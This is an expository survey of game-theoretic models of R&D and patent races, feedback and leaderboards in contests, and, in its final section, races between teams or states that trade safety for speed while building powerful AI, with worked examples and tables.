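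Hopenhayn and Squintani (2011), in *Preemption Games with Private Information*, solved a model in which two firms each decide when to file for a patent, and each firm's product improves by random amounts that only it sees. They found equilibria in which each firm files once its product reaches a standard that falls over time as the fear of being beaten grows. The falling standard also makes beliefs easy to calculate. If the rival has not filed, its product must be below today's standard, which implies everything the firm inferred earlier.

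Hopenhayn and Squintani found that races last longer when progress is hidden than when it is public, even though firms' fear of being beaten grows with time. If both firms can see that one product is nearly good enough to launch, each tries to launch before the other, and both end up launching poor products. If progress is hidden, a firm doesn't know whether its rival is close to launching, so it has less reason to rush. Leaks therefore lead firms to patent sooner, when their inventions are less significant. Stronger patents can lead firms to wait and patent more significant inventions when research is costly compared with development, because they raise the reward for waiting by more than they raise the value of the present invention.

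*Potential Competition in Preemption Games* studies races that rivals enter at secret times, so a firm does not know whether it has a rival. It concludes that private information tends to reduce the waste caused by rushing. In these races, competitive pressure can rise and then fall, unlike when a firm knows a rival is at work.

The prize may also go to the best result rather than the first. In 2016 the economists Christian Seel and Philipp Strack studied contestants whose results improve on average but fluctuate at random. Each sees only its own result and decides when to stop, and the highest final result wins. Suppose the prize is 100, work costs 50 a year, and results improve by 1 a year on average. If the standard deviation of a year's progress is 1, each of two contestants expects a payoff of 30. With a standard deviation of 0.5, each expects 16. Without any randomness, each expects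 zero, as in an all-pay contest between equals who know each other's ability. Randomness saves the contestants money because those who have been lucky stop early to protect their result and those who have been unlucky give up.

### When the goal may be impossible

A firm's fear of a rival whose progress it can't see depends on knowing that the goal can be reached. In 1991 the economist Jay Pil Choi studied a race in which firms can see each other's breakthroughs but don't know how hard the first stage is. A rival's success is partly good news for a firm because it suggests that the first stage is easier than the firm had feared. Lack of success is likewise bad news about the project.

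*Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (Song and Zhao, 2018) combines this pessimism with the fear of a hidden rival. Suppose again that there are two breakthroughs, each arriving at a rate of 1 per year, but that the first has only a 90 per cent chance of being possible. A firm has worked for t years without making it. If the firm is alone, the odds that the first breakthrough is possible have fallen from 9 to 9e^(−t). If it has a rival whose progress is hidden, and the rival has not yet made both breakthroughs, the odds are 9e^(−2t)·(1 + t). If it would have seen any breakthrough by its rival and has seen none, they are 9e^(−2t).

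| Years without success | Chance it is possible: no rival | Hidden rival | Visible rival | Chance that a hidden rival has made the first breakthrough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 85% | 83% | 77% | 28% |
| 1 | 77% | 71% | 55% | 35% |
| 2 | 55% | 33% | 14% | 22% |
| 3 | 31% | 8% | 2% | 6% |

The last column shows the combined effect of fear and pessimism. During the first year, the firm grows more worried that its rival is ahead. After that, it increasingly suspects that neither can succeed, and its fear of the rival fades. A hidden rival's silence is weaker evidence against the project than a visible rival's failure, because the hidden rival may have made the first breakthrough.

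Fear and pessimism can both make a firm quit, but they affect the chance that anyone succeeds in different ways. Suppose the final prize is 100 and only the first stage costs money, at 60 a year. A firm with no rival quits after 1.8 years, when the chance that the breakthrough is possible has fallen to 60 per cent.

When a firm has a rival, it may be unable to see the rival's progress or whether the rival has quit. Suppose a firm makes the first breakthrough just before it would have quit. If its rival has not made the breakthrough, the firm is certain to win, because the rival is about to quit too. If the rival has made it, the firm wins half the time. In equilibrium, both firms quit after 0.8 years without the breakthrough. They would stay for 1.3 years if they worried only about whether the project was possible, but each also worries that its rival is ahead.

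As a result, competition can make success less likely. If the breakthrough is possible, at least one of two competing firms makes it 79 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent for a single firm. Song and Zhao found the same effect in a model where firms can also announce their progress. They suggest that a government may do better to give a project to one firm if it badly needs the project to succeed. This advice applies when the first stage is probably possible and research is expensive. If the chance that it is possible is only 50 per cent and research costs 10 a year, fear shortens the two firms' search only from 1.6 years to 1.3. In that case, if the breakthrough is possible, two firms succeed 93 per cent of the time, compared with 89 per cent for one.

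### Learning from a rival that stays in the race

Firms can often see whether a rival is still working on a project, even if they see nothing else. In *Competitive experimentation with private information*, Moscarini and Squintani (2010) studied a race in which each firm starts with private evidence about how promising the project is and can see when the other quits.

In one example, two firms don't know the hazard rate, but they can estimate it by dividing the number of successes so far by the years of work. Both know of one earlier success, which took a year. Each has also run a secret pilot study that succeeded, and only that firm knows how long its pilot took. Research is worth its cost while the estimated hazard rate is above 0.5. If both pilots took a year and the firms share this information, they count three successes and quit when the total reaches six years of work. The earlier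 success and the pilots account for three of those years, so each firm works for another 1.5 years before quitting.

If the pilots are secret, a firm that sees its rival still working infers that the rival's pilot went at least as well as its own. This makes both firms more optimistic, and they stay for 1.78 years. If both pilots took two years, they stay for 1.1 years instead of 0.5.

Suppose one firm's pilot took half a year and the other's took a year. The firm with the slower pilot quits after 1.78 years. The other had planned to stay for 2.13 years, but when it sees its rival leave, it can work out how long the rival's pilot took. It now counts three successes in 6.05 years, just too few to justify continuing, so it quits at once and wishes it had left slightly earlier. Moscarini and Squintani call this the survivor's curse. A firm with a much faster pilot would carry on alone, and its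 rival might then regret leaving too soon.

A rival's decision to stay in this race is good news about the project, and it doesn't make the rival any more likely to succeed first if the project works. Firms therefore hold out much longer than in a war of attrition, where a rival's decision to stay is bad news.

Moscarini and Squintani suggest a test for this kind of private information. Firms with different costs would quit at different times if they shared their evidence, so if they quit together, they were probably relying on each other's judgment. One possible example is the "fifth-generation computer", which teams in Japan, the United States and Europe pursued in the 1980s and all abandoned around the start of the 1990s. But shared bad news, such as the commercial failure of the first machines, could also explain why they quit together. A 2021 study by Krieger, cited by Bobtcheff, Levy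 and Mariotti, provides better evidence. It found that drug companies are more likely to drop a project after a rival with a similar technology drops out, even though they then have less reason to fear being beaten.

### How better information can help a rival more

A firm can also reveal too much to rivals that watch it. *Startups and Upstarts* (Awaya and Krishna, 2021) studies a race between an established firm and a startup that differ only in that the established firm has better information about whether the innovation is possible.

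Suppose the innovation is possible with a probability of one half, in which case each firm succeeds at a rate of 1 per year. The prize is 100 and research costs 20 a year, so a firm should quit when its estimate of the probability falls to 20 per cent. Before the race, each firm receives a private report on whether the innovation is possible. The established firm's report is right 80 per cent of the time and the startup's 70 per cent. Each firm can see when the other quits. The equilibrium that Awaya and Krishna describe then gives these results:

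| Established firm's report | Startup's report | Established firm works for up to | Startup works for up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | 1.81 years | 1.81 years |
| Good | Bad | 0.96 years | 0.96 years |
| Bad | Good | 0 | 0.85 years |
| Bad | Bad | 0 | 0 |

If the established firm's report is bad, it puts the probability at exactly 20 per cent and doesn't start. The startup sees this and learns, without working first, that the more accurate report is bad. If the startup's own report is good, it puts the probability at 37 per cent and works alone. The established firm could learn the startup's report only by working for nearly a year, which isn't worthwhile if its own report is bad.

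If the innovation is possible, the startup wins 45.5 per cent of the time and the established firm 37.5 per cent. The startup's expected payoff is 13.7 and the established firm's is 12.6. A startup that carries on after a better-informed firm has given up is acting rationally, though an observer might think it overconfident.

Awaya and Krishna proved that the equilibrium favouring the startup is the only one if the established firm's report is much more accurate than the startup's. If the two reports are almost equally accurate, there can be another equilibrium in which the firms' roles are reversed. Even when the equilibrium favours the startup, the established firm earns more as its report becomes more accurate, so it would gain nothing by dismissing its experts. It is at a disadvantage because the startup can see how it acts on their advice.

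The established firm loses this disadvantage if neither firm can see the other quit. In the unique equilibrium for these numbers, the established firm then gets 13.6 and the startup 11.2. They win equally often if the innovation is possible, but the startup wastes more money if it is not. A well-informed firm therefore has reason to hide whether it is still in the race, and a poorly informed rival would like to know.

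### Being first or being right

A firm may not know what its rival has found or done. A carmaker, for example, might not know that a competitor has begun preparing to mass-produce a self-driving car, or that it has abandoned the idea. Bai (2022), in *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption*, models two firms that can pay to investigate a technology before they launch it or drop it. The first to launch earns more than the second, but launching a technology that doesn't work loses money.

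An investigation can prove that the technology works or that it doesn't. In Bai's model, proof that it doesn't work would arrive faster than proof that it does, so a firm that has found nothing becomes more confident that it works. If bad news arrives at a rate of 2 per year and good news at a rate of 1, a year without news raises the firm's estimate that the technology works from 30 to 54 per cent. But the rival is probably becoming more confident too, which raises the risk that it will launch first.

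A single firm would investigate until it reached a certain level of confidence and then act. With a rival, that plan fails, because if one firm were sure to launch at a known moment, the other would want to launch just before it. Bai found that the firms randomise instead, in a way that depends on how hopeful they are at the start:

- If they are pessimistic, they randomise over whether to investigate at all or drop the technology at once.
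- If they are less pessimistic, they investigate for a while and then launch at a random time.
- If they are fairly optimistic, there is an equilibrium in which they launch or drop the technology at random, without investigating it.

This last equilibrium exists even if investigating is free, because delay still carries the risk of being beaten.

How carefully a firm investigates depends on which of its rival's decisions it can see. Bai reports that if launches are visible but exits may not be, as in the work of Bobtcheff and colleagues, a firm that has seen no launch has to consider that its rival may have found bad news and quit, so it investigates for longer before launching. If launches are hidden as well, firms are more afraid of being late and investigate less.

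Sharing results can also make research more thorough. In *Experimentation, Learning, and Preemption*, Hoppe-Wewetzer, Katsenos and Ozdenoren (2021) found that competition reduces experimentation, but that researchers who are uncertain whether a breakthrough is possible may experiment more if they share their results than if they keep them private. Hopenhayn and Squintani concluded nearly the opposite, that hidden progress makes firms wait longer. Their firms know that their inventions are valuable and only have to decide when to stop improving them, so seeing a rival's progress gives them a reason to hurry. Firms that doubt whether the goal can be reached also learn from a rival's results that it may be worth continuing.

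## Showing competitors where they stand during a contest

Many contests have an organiser who can measure competitors' progress and decide whether to announce it, whereas rival laboratories have to guess how far the others have got. Ederer (2010), in *Feedback and Motivation in Dynamic Tournaments*, gives examples of organisers making opposite choices. Football leagues usually play the last round's matches at the same time so that teams don't know what result they need, while runners hear their split times. Because a competitor's position depends on what she has already done, a plan to announce it can change her effort before the announcement as well as after.

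### Two hearings and a running score

Suppose the judge holds two hearings about the siblings' house. At each one, a sibling scores one point per day of preparation, plus or minus some luck, and the sibling with the higher total wins the house. The house is worth 100 to each of them, and preparing *a* days for a hearing costs *a*²/4, so each extra day costs more than the last. At each hearing, the difference between the siblings' luck follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 points. After the first hearing, the siblings learn the gap between their scores only if the judge announces it.

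One more day of preparation matters only if it changes who wins. If the sister leads by x points and both siblings prepare equally, an extra day raises either sibling's chance of winning by φ(x), the height of the normal curve at x. That increase is worth 100·φ(x) to each of them. After a days of preparation, the burden of another day is a/2, so both prepare for 200·φ(x) days.

| Sister's lead after the first hearing | Days each sibling prepares for the second | Sister's chance of winning |
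|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 8.0 | 50% |
| 5 points | 7.0 | 69% |
| 10 points | 4.8 | 84% |
| 20 points | 1.1 | 98% |
| Not announced | 5.6 | 50% |

When the gap is below 8.3 points, which happens six times in ten, the announcement makes both siblings work harder. When the gap is wider, both ease off equally, leaving aside any gambles the trailing sibling might take to catch up.

These effects cancel exactly, and the siblings average 5.6 days with or without the announcement. An extra day is worth 2.8 on average either way, and with this cost formula effort is proportional to that worth. Aoyagi (2010), in *Information Feedback in a Dynamic Tournament*, proved that whenever the cost of effort is quadratic, as it is here, average effort in a symmetric equilibrium is the same whatever the judge reveals. The announcement still leaves the siblings worse off, because uneven effort costs more than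 steady effort. Their preparation for the second hearing costs each of them 9.2 on average instead of 8.0.

With other costs, the announcement changes average effort. Suppose the cost of an extra day rises with the square of the days already worked. Announcing a narrow gap then adds few days of work and announcing a wide one removes many, so on average the announcement lowers effort for the second hearing by 3 per cent. If the cost of an extra day instead rises with the square root of the days already worked, announcing the gap raises effort by 15 per cent. (Both figures assume that the siblings would still work 5.6 days without an announcement.) Aoyagi showed that silence produces the most effort whenever marginal cost is convex, as in the first case, and that full disclosure does whenever it is concave, as in the second. If marginal cost is convex at low effort and concave at high effort,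 announcing only narrow gaps produces more effort than announcing every gap.

This advice is hard for an organiser to follow because it depends on how quickly the cost of effort accelerates, and Aoyagi notes that economists don't agree on that. *When to Release Feedback in a Dynamic Tournament* (2018) finds that the timing of feedback changes the size of its effect on total effort but not whether that effect is positive or negative, and that the effect is largest when feedback comes after the halfway point.

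### Effort before the announcement

In the example, both siblings work 5.6 days for the first hearing whether or not the judge will announce the gap. The sister doesn't work harder to build a discouraging lead because an extra day discourages her brother only if she turns out to be ahead. If she is behind, it narrows the gap and makes him work harder. The two cases are equally likely, so on average she gains nothing from the effect on his effort.

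This balance may not hold if the siblings are also learning how able they are. Ederer compared two ways unknown ability could affect the score. If ability simply adds points, nothing important changes, because it doesn't affect what a day of work achieves. But if ability multiplies effort, a sibling who learns that she is ahead infers that her work is probably productive and does more of it, while her brother loses confidence and does less. Each therefore has a reason to work harder before the announcement, to make the other less confident. In equilibrium each expects the other to do this, so neither is fooled, but both still do the extra work.

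The announcement also shifts work towards the more able sibling. Suppose that without the announcement, they expect abilities of 1 each and work 10 days each, scoring 20 points together on average. If the gap leads them to expect abilities of 1.2 and 0.8, they work 12 and 8 days. Total effort is unchanged, but the expected total score rises to 1.2 × 12 + 0.8 × 8 = 20.8.

This calculation assumes that the closeness of the contest doesn't matter, which is true if luck is uniformly distributed. If luck is normally distributed, wide gaps discourage both siblings again, and either policy can be better. In Ederer's numerical example, where abilities average 1, feedback raises total output if their variance is 1 but lowers both effort and output if it is 0.5. More variation doesn't always favour feedback, because the two competitors' efforts can become too unequal. Ederer concludes that a manager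 should tell workers how to improve but not how likely they are to be promoted, and that the two kinds of information are hard to separate in practice.

As with hidden abilities, the judge has to commit to a policy in advance. If he could lie about the gap, he would always say the siblings were level, and they would ignore him. Ederer points out that a judge who could only report the true gap or stay silent would end up revealing everything.

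### When there is no luck

Feedback can also be irrelevant when the higher total is certain to win. *Feedback in Dynamic Contests* (Goel, Yan and Zeidel, 2025) studies an all-pay contest in which two players bid in two stages and each player's bids are added together. Suppose the house is worth 100 days of work to each sibling, and the judge reveals that the sister has already worked 25 days and the brother none. In equilibrium, each does no more work with a probability of one quarter and otherwise picks a final total at random between 25 and 100 days. The sister's total averages 53.1 days and the brother's 46.9, which add up to the value of the house, just as they would without a first stage. Goel and colleagues proved that the average combined total is the same under a wide range of feedback policies.

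In equilibrium, at least one player does nothing in the first stage. If both work in that stage, they cannot recover the days spent, and the contest becomes more wasteful. For example, if two siblings have worked 50 and 25 days when the judge reveals their efforts, they work an average of 150 days between them over the whole contest, and each loses the equivalent of 25 days on average.

Goel and colleagues tested the theory on 180 students, who bid for a prize of 20 dirhams. Depending on the policy, students learned after the first stage their rival's exact bid, whether it was at least 5, whether it was at least 10, or only who was ahead. Total bids exceeded the value of the prize by 7 to 9 per cent under all four policies, with no significant difference between them. But the experiment could easily have missed a difference of 5 per cent of the prize. It also did not compare any of the policies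 with giving no feedback, which students experienced only in practice rounds.

Although the totals were similar, the students' behaviour differed from the theory. In theory, when one player leads by half the value of the prize, each should be 50 percentage points more likely to add nothing than when they are level. Among students who saw exact bids, those behind were estimated to be only about 30 points more likely to add nothing, and those ahead hardly changed. Students who had already spent more were also less likely to stop, as if they wanted to justify what they had spent.

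### When the goal may be out of reach

In all these contests someone is sure to win the prize, but a research contest can fail. A rival's success makes the rival more likely to win, but it also suggests that the goal can be reached, as in the race that Choi studied. In *Designing Dynamic Contests*, Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir (2019) asked what an organiser should announce when both effects are present.

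Suppose two firms again need two breakthroughs to make a vaccine, and research costs each of them 25 a year. The first breakthrough arrives at a rate of 1 per year, if it is possible, and the second at a rate of 0.25. A firm that has made the first breakthrough will carry on if the prize is at least 100. A firm that learns its rival has made the first breakthrough before it needs a prize of at least 150 to continue, because it still has to pay for the first stage and may then lose. With a prize of 120, the trailing firm therefore quits when it learns of its rival's breakthrough. With a prize of 150 or more, a firm that was about to quit because it thought the goal impossible may stay in the race after hearing the same news.

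A live leaderboard spreads this good news at once, but it also makes firms lose hope faster because they see each other's failures. Suppose the firms are working only for an award of 100 for the first breakthrough, and the breakthrough has a 50 per cent chance of being possible. With a live leaderboard, both quit after 6.6 months without success, when that chance has fallen to 25 per cent. If the breakthrough is possible, there is a 67 per cent chance that at least one firm makes it before they quit.

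Now suppose the organiser stays silent for 7.5 months and splits the award if both firms have succeeded by then. An award of 93 costs the organiser the same on average, and both firms work for the whole period. If the breakthrough is possible, at least one firm achieves it 71 per cent of the time. The risk of sharing the award discourages the firms a little, but each sees only its own failures, so they lose hope more slowly.

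After 7.5 months, the organiser should announce whether either firm has made the breakthrough. By then, a firm without it believes there is a 35 per cent chance that the breakthrough is possible. If the organiser announces that the rival has made it, the firm knows it is possible and stays in the race, provided the final prize is large enough. If neither has made it, both quit. When the breakthrough is possible, exactly one firm has made it by this point about half the time, and in all those cases the other firm would quit if the organiser never announced anything.

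Bimpikis and colleagues proved that a silent period of the right length beats a live leaderboard that costs the same on average, as long as the final prize is large enough to keep a firm competing after it falls behind. A silent period followed by an announcement also beats a single final prize with no announcements if the second stage is very slow and the first breakthrough looks unlikely at the start. Without a silent period, the organiser has to choose between the single prize, which makes it more likely that someone finishes, and a live leaderboard, which brings a faster finish when someone does.

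A firm that claims an award for an intermediate step reveals its progress to its rivals. Netflix, for example, offered the Netflix Prize for a 10 per cent improvement in its algorithm for recommending films, and included a first progress prize for a 1 per cent improvement.

Silence can help for a different reason if competitors don't know whether their own work has succeeded. In *Prizes and Feedback in Dynamic Contests* (Ely, Georgiadis and Rayo, 2026), each player can succeed only once, so a player who learned of her success would stop working. An organiser who wants the most total effort says nothing for a while, which keeps everyone working, and then reveals each success as it happens. Players who succeed early get a better chance at the prize than those who succeed late. A law firm might do something similar by giving associates extra credit towards partnership for successes before a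 certain date.

In other models, the change is gradual rather than abrupt. *Dynamic Development Contests* (Khorasani, Körpeoğlu and Krishnan, 2024) considers an organiser who wants a project finished quickly but cannot afford a large enough reward. The organiser's best policy is to disclose progress immediately, but only with some probability, which never falls as the contest goes on.

### Leaderboards and feedback in practice

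Gross (2017), in *Performance feedback in competitive product development*, examined 4,294 online tournaments in which designers compete to create commercial logos and the client may comment on early entries. Feedback reduced participation but improved the quality of later entries, so its net effect on the number of high-quality logos could have been positive or negative. Gross estimated the designers' effort costs and simulated the tournaments under different feedback policies. The simulations suggest that feedback increases the number of high-quality logos overall.

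That gain doesn't show that knowing one's position motivates people, because comments on a logo also tell a designer how to improve it. Ederer would have managers share this kind of information. The balance between the two effects depends on how well the model measures effort costs.

Public leaderboards come closer to giving competitors only information about their position. The data-science platform Kaggle runs contests in which entrants submit predictions, see their scores and try again. In the working paper *Dynamic Tournament Design*, Lemus and Marshall (2018) used 55 of these contests to estimate a model of when players keep submitting, then simulated changes to the rules. Changing the information players received affected outcomes more than changing the division of prizes or limiting entry. In the published version, Lemus and Marshall (2021) checked the model against an experiment with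 student competitions and concluded that a leaderboard improves outcomes on average, although it discourages some players.

Goel and colleagues report that a laboratory study of public leaderboards by Hudja, Roberson and Rosokha got results that contrast with those of Lemus and Marshall. In theory, the effect of showing competitors where they stand can be positive or negative, depending on the cost of effort, the amount of luck and what competitors learn about themselves, so the results need not agree.

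An organiser who keeps the leaderboard can still try to offset the discouragement it causes by changing how prize money is awarded. Most online contests award the whole prize based on the final ranking. In *Contingent Prizes in Dynamic Contests*, Lemus and Marshall (2025) propose prizes that depend on how the contest has gone so far, and they support the idea with a structural model and a randomised trial.

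## Cutting corners on safety when rivals' capabilities are uncertain

The firms and contestants described so far risk only their own time and money, but some technologies can harm everyone if their developer is careless. How much safety competitors give up for speed when they race to develop such a technology depends on what they know about each other. Most later work on this problem draws on a model built by Armstrong and colleagues.

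### Buying speed with safety

In their model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and µ, independently of the others. Each team chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works safely, where e is the level of enmity between teams.

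µ measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. A team that drops all its precautions raises its score by 1. Doing so rarely makes up for a difference in capability if µ is 10, but always does if µ is 0.5.

Suppose first that no team knows any capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same safety s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Each extra win is worth e·s to it, the difference between its own success and a rival's. But in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway, disaster becomes more likely by ε. The gain and the loss are equal when

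s = µ/(e·n)

Now suppose that each team knows its own capability x but not its rivals'. With two teams, try a plan in which safety is a fixed fraction k of capability. A team's score is then (1 − k)·x, so by cutting its safety by ε it also beats a rival whose capability is up to ε/(1 − k) higher than its own. Its chance of winning rises by ε/((1 − k)·µ), and each extra win is worth e·k·x. The loss is ε times x/µ, its chance of winning anyway. Setting the two equal gives k = 1/(1 + e). With n teams, the same steps give

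s(x) = x/(e·n − e + 1)

Finally, suppose that all capabilities are public. Let the best team lead the second-best by a gap Δ, and let its safety be s. To overtake it, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which would also be its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − e)·s. The leader can therefore keep its safety as high as

s = Δ/e

without tempting the second team to overtake. If the two teams are exactly level, neither keeps any safety. In all three cases, a formula that gives more than 1 means full safety.

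### Why more information can mean more danger

With two teams and an enmity of 1, so that a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, the chance of disaster is:

| µ | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 10 | 0% | 1% | 10% |

Armstrong and colleagues call this an example of an information hazard, a harm caused by true information becoming known. The teams in the model take more risk because they are better informed, even though nobody lies or makes a mistake.

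Under private information, a team that knows it is weak expects to lose, so it gives up little by cutting corners. Since the stronger team always wins, a disaster requires both teams to be fairly weak, and the chance of that falls as 1/µ². Under public information, even two very capable teams cut corners if they are close in capability, and the chance that they are close falls only as 1/µ. A team that knows neither its own capability nor its rival's has neither reason to gamble. It might be weak, but it might also be about to win, and then it would suffer the full consequences of its carelessness.

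The safest regime therefore requires each team to be ignorant of its own capability, and secrecy between rivals cannot achieve that. If two laboratories stop publishing their results, they move from public towards private information. This cuts the chance of disaster from 42 to 33 per cent at µ = 2 and changes nothing at µ = 1. To reach the safest regime, in the first column, they would also have to stop measuring their own progress. No competitor would choose to do that, and it would make other kinds of accident more likely.

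### When rivals mind less about losing

With lower enmity, private information can become more dangerous than public information. The next table keeps two teams and sets µ to 1.

| Enmity | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 39% | 10% |

When capabilities are public, teams that hardly mind losing have little reason to overtake each other, so the leader can be careful. The race stays dangerous when capabilities are private, because weaker teams' recklessness leads stronger teams to cut safety too. The weakest possible team almost never wins, so it loses almost nothing by dropping its precautions. A slightly stronger team then has to cut its own safety to avoid being beaten by a more reckless rival, and the same reasoning applies to the next stronger team. At an enmity of 0.1, a team cuts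 corners mainly because it fears the disaster that a weaker rival might cause.

The reversal also depends on µ. At an enmity of 0.5, public information is safer when µ is below about 1.7, and private information is safer above that. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that outsiders might encourage teams to share knowledge when capability matters little and enmity is low, and to keep it secret otherwise. They add that secrecy can make it harder for teams to build the trust an agreement would require.

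Lower enmity makes the race safer in all three regimes, so reducing it helps even when policymakers do not know which regime applies. Armstrong and colleagues suggest doing this through joint projects, shared discoveries and common aims.

### Adding luck

In this model the team with the highest score is certain to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues relaxed this assumption for two states, which choose safety in the same way but win with a probability given by the logistic rule with decisiveness m.

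Two states that know they are exactly level show most simply what luck does. A small cut ε in one state's safety raises its chance of winning by m·ε/4. Each extra win is worth e·s, and the cost is ε times its chance of winning anyway, which is one half. Both states therefore keep

s = 2/(m·e)

At an enmity of 0.9, each state keeps a safety level of 0.11 if m is 20, 0.22 if m is 10 and 0.44 if m is 5. If m is below 2.2, both keep full safety because cutting corners would gain them too little. If luck played no part, neither would keep any safety.

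Emery-Xu and colleagues proved that making a race more decisive never makes it safer when states know nobody's capability or only their own. When all capabilities are public, they proved only that a race without luck is more dangerous than one decided almost entirely by luck. In their simulations, danger rises steeply with decisiveness, m, then falls slightly once m is above about 20. They also concluded that a race is never more dangerous when states know nobody's capability than when each knows its own.

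For states without any information, their formula is that of Armstrong and colleagues with a correction for luck:

s = µ/(2e·[F(µ) − F(0)])

F is the distribution of a rival's capability plus luck. The bracket equals 1 without luck and shrinks towards 0 as luck grows, because a small cut in safety then raises the chance of winning by less. With µ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, the values in Emery-Xu and colleagues' main illustration, the states keep a safety of 0.8 without luck, 0.95 at m = 6, and full safety when m is below about 4.8.

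### Does luck make openness safer?

The best-known result of Emery-Xu and colleagues is about whether public or private information is more dangerous. In their illustration, public information is more dangerous when m is above 6, and private information when m is below 6. An earlier version of the paper, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, concludes outright that the information hazard found by Armstrong and colleagues exists only when decisiveness is high.

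They explain the switch by where the danger comes from. When capabilities are public, the danger comes from states that are nearly level, and luck quickly reduces what such states gain by cutting corners. When capabilities are private, it comes from weak states, and the typical winner is well ahead of the loser, so a little luck changes the winner's prospects less. Both regimes become safer as luck matters more, but on this account safety improves faster when capabilities are public.

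The calculation behind the switch has a flaw, however. The formula for private information treats luck as an addition to each state's capability, but in the model luck affects performance, which is capability minus safety. More capable states give up part of their advantage for safety, so performances are closer together than capabilities. At m = 6, the formula gives a state with the highest possible capability a 92 per cent chance of winning, but if both states followed the formula, that chance would be only 83 per cent. The state would also expect a higher payoff from full safety (0.711) than from the safety of 0.84 that the formula prescribes (0.708), so the formula does not describe an equilibrium unless luck is absent.

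The table compares the formula with an approximate numerical solution in which each state does choose its best safety.

| Decisiveness m | No information | Private, by the formula | Private, solved numerically | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 36% | 22% | 31% |
| 6 | 5% | 43% | 35% | 44% |
| No luck | 20% | 49% | 49% | 49% |

The formula reproduces the switch, with private information more dangerous at m = 4 and public information slightly more dangerous at m = 6. In the numerical solution, public information is more dangerous at both values. This removes the main reason for advising rivals to reveal their capabilities while a technology is young and luck matters a lot, at least when enmity is high. Openness can still be safer when enmity is low, for the reason Armstrong and colleagues gave.

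The bottom row also shows that these parameters are a special case. Without luck, the danger is almost exactly the same under private and public information, at about 49.5 per cent. Under public information, it reaches about 52 per cent at m = 10 before falling back to that level, so a graph that stops at a moderate m shows a gap that closes at larger m.

A second formula needs a correction too. Emery-Xu and colleagues state that, without luck, public information is more dangerous when µ exceeds ((1 + e)³ + e²)/(3e). The August 2023 manuscript by Emery-Xu and colleagues and the published article both print the cube. If µ is at least 1 + e, the disaster risks derived by Armstrong and colleagues give a square instead:

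µ > ((1 + e)² + e²)/(3e)

At an enmity of 1 and µ = 2, the chance of disaster is 42 per cent with public information and 33 per cent with private information, although the printed condition implies that public information is more dangerous only when µ is above 3. The cube in that condition is probably a misprint, and it makes the information hazard look rarer than it is.

### When the loser can cause a disaster too

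In the model so far, only the winner's precautions affect safety. In practice, states test dangerous technologies before anyone has won, and a failed test can be as harmful as a failed launch. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore define overall safety as a weighted average, with weight γ on the winner's safety and 1 − γ on the loser's.

Each state then keeps less of the benefit of its own caution. If states know nothing about capabilities, their safety is multiplied by

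γ + (1 − γ)·(1 − e)

With an enmity of 0.9 and equal weights, this is 0.55, so in the illustration without luck, safety falls from 0.8 to 0.44 and the chance of disaster rises from 20 to 56 per cent. The same problem affects other shared goods. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite evidence that states have cut sulphur emissions far more than nitrogen oxide emissions, because a state keeps more of the benefit of cutting sulphur.

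Under private information, the loser's influence also changes which states are most dangerous. If enmity is below 1, the weakest states become more careful, because their precautions matter even when they lose. States of fairly high capability become the most reckless, and they win more often. Under public information, the chance of disaster rises steadily with the loser's influence in simulations at m = 5 and m = 10.

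High enmity, high decisiveness and a large weight on the loser reinforce one another. In the simulations, races with high decisiveness or nearly equal weights quickly become very dangerous even when enmity is low. Emery-Xu and colleagues also let states differ in how much they fear a disaster. A state that fears it more still cuts back on safety when its rival is less cautious.

### Are distant rivals safer?

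In the public-information models above, a wide gap makes a race safer. The next table shows how this works when m is 6, enmity is 0.9 and only the winner can cause a disaster.

| Gap in capability | Leader's safety | Laggard's safety | Leader's chance of winning | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 50% | 63% |
| 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 70% | 50% |
| 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.29 | 80% | 25% |
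| 1.08 | 1 | 0.29 | 90% | 7% |

The laggard keeps cutting corners on safety as it falls further behind, but this rarely matters because it rarely wins. The conclusion that contests are safer when rivals are far apart in capability therefore holds only if the laggard can't cause harm without winning.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race between two states to deploy a technology. Each state's technical knowledge grows at random from level 1 to level 3, and both states can see each other's level. In each period, a state can wait or try to deploy the technology, and it can choose a more or less capable version. A more capable version is more likely to win the race, but also more likely to cause a disaster if the state does not yet understand it well. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can no longer cause a disaster. A state gets 0 if it wins,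 −e if it loses and −1 if there is a disaster.

They found that a close race is more dangerous than an unequal one if enmity is only moderate or the laggard is too weak to gain much by cutting corners. But if enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, an unequal race is more dangerous, and the risk falls when the laggard catches up. They compare this to a running race, in which the runners tempted to cut a corner are a little way behind the leaders, who run side by side, and ahead of those at the back, who have given up.

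An example shows why both conditions matter. Suppose the laggard is sure to lose if it waits. If it deploys now, it has a 35 per cent chance of winning and a 15 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and otherwise it loses. It does better to deploy if its enmity is above 0.3. With poorer technology that gives it only a 5 per cent chance of winning and the same chance of disaster, it does better to deploy only if its enmity is above 0.75.

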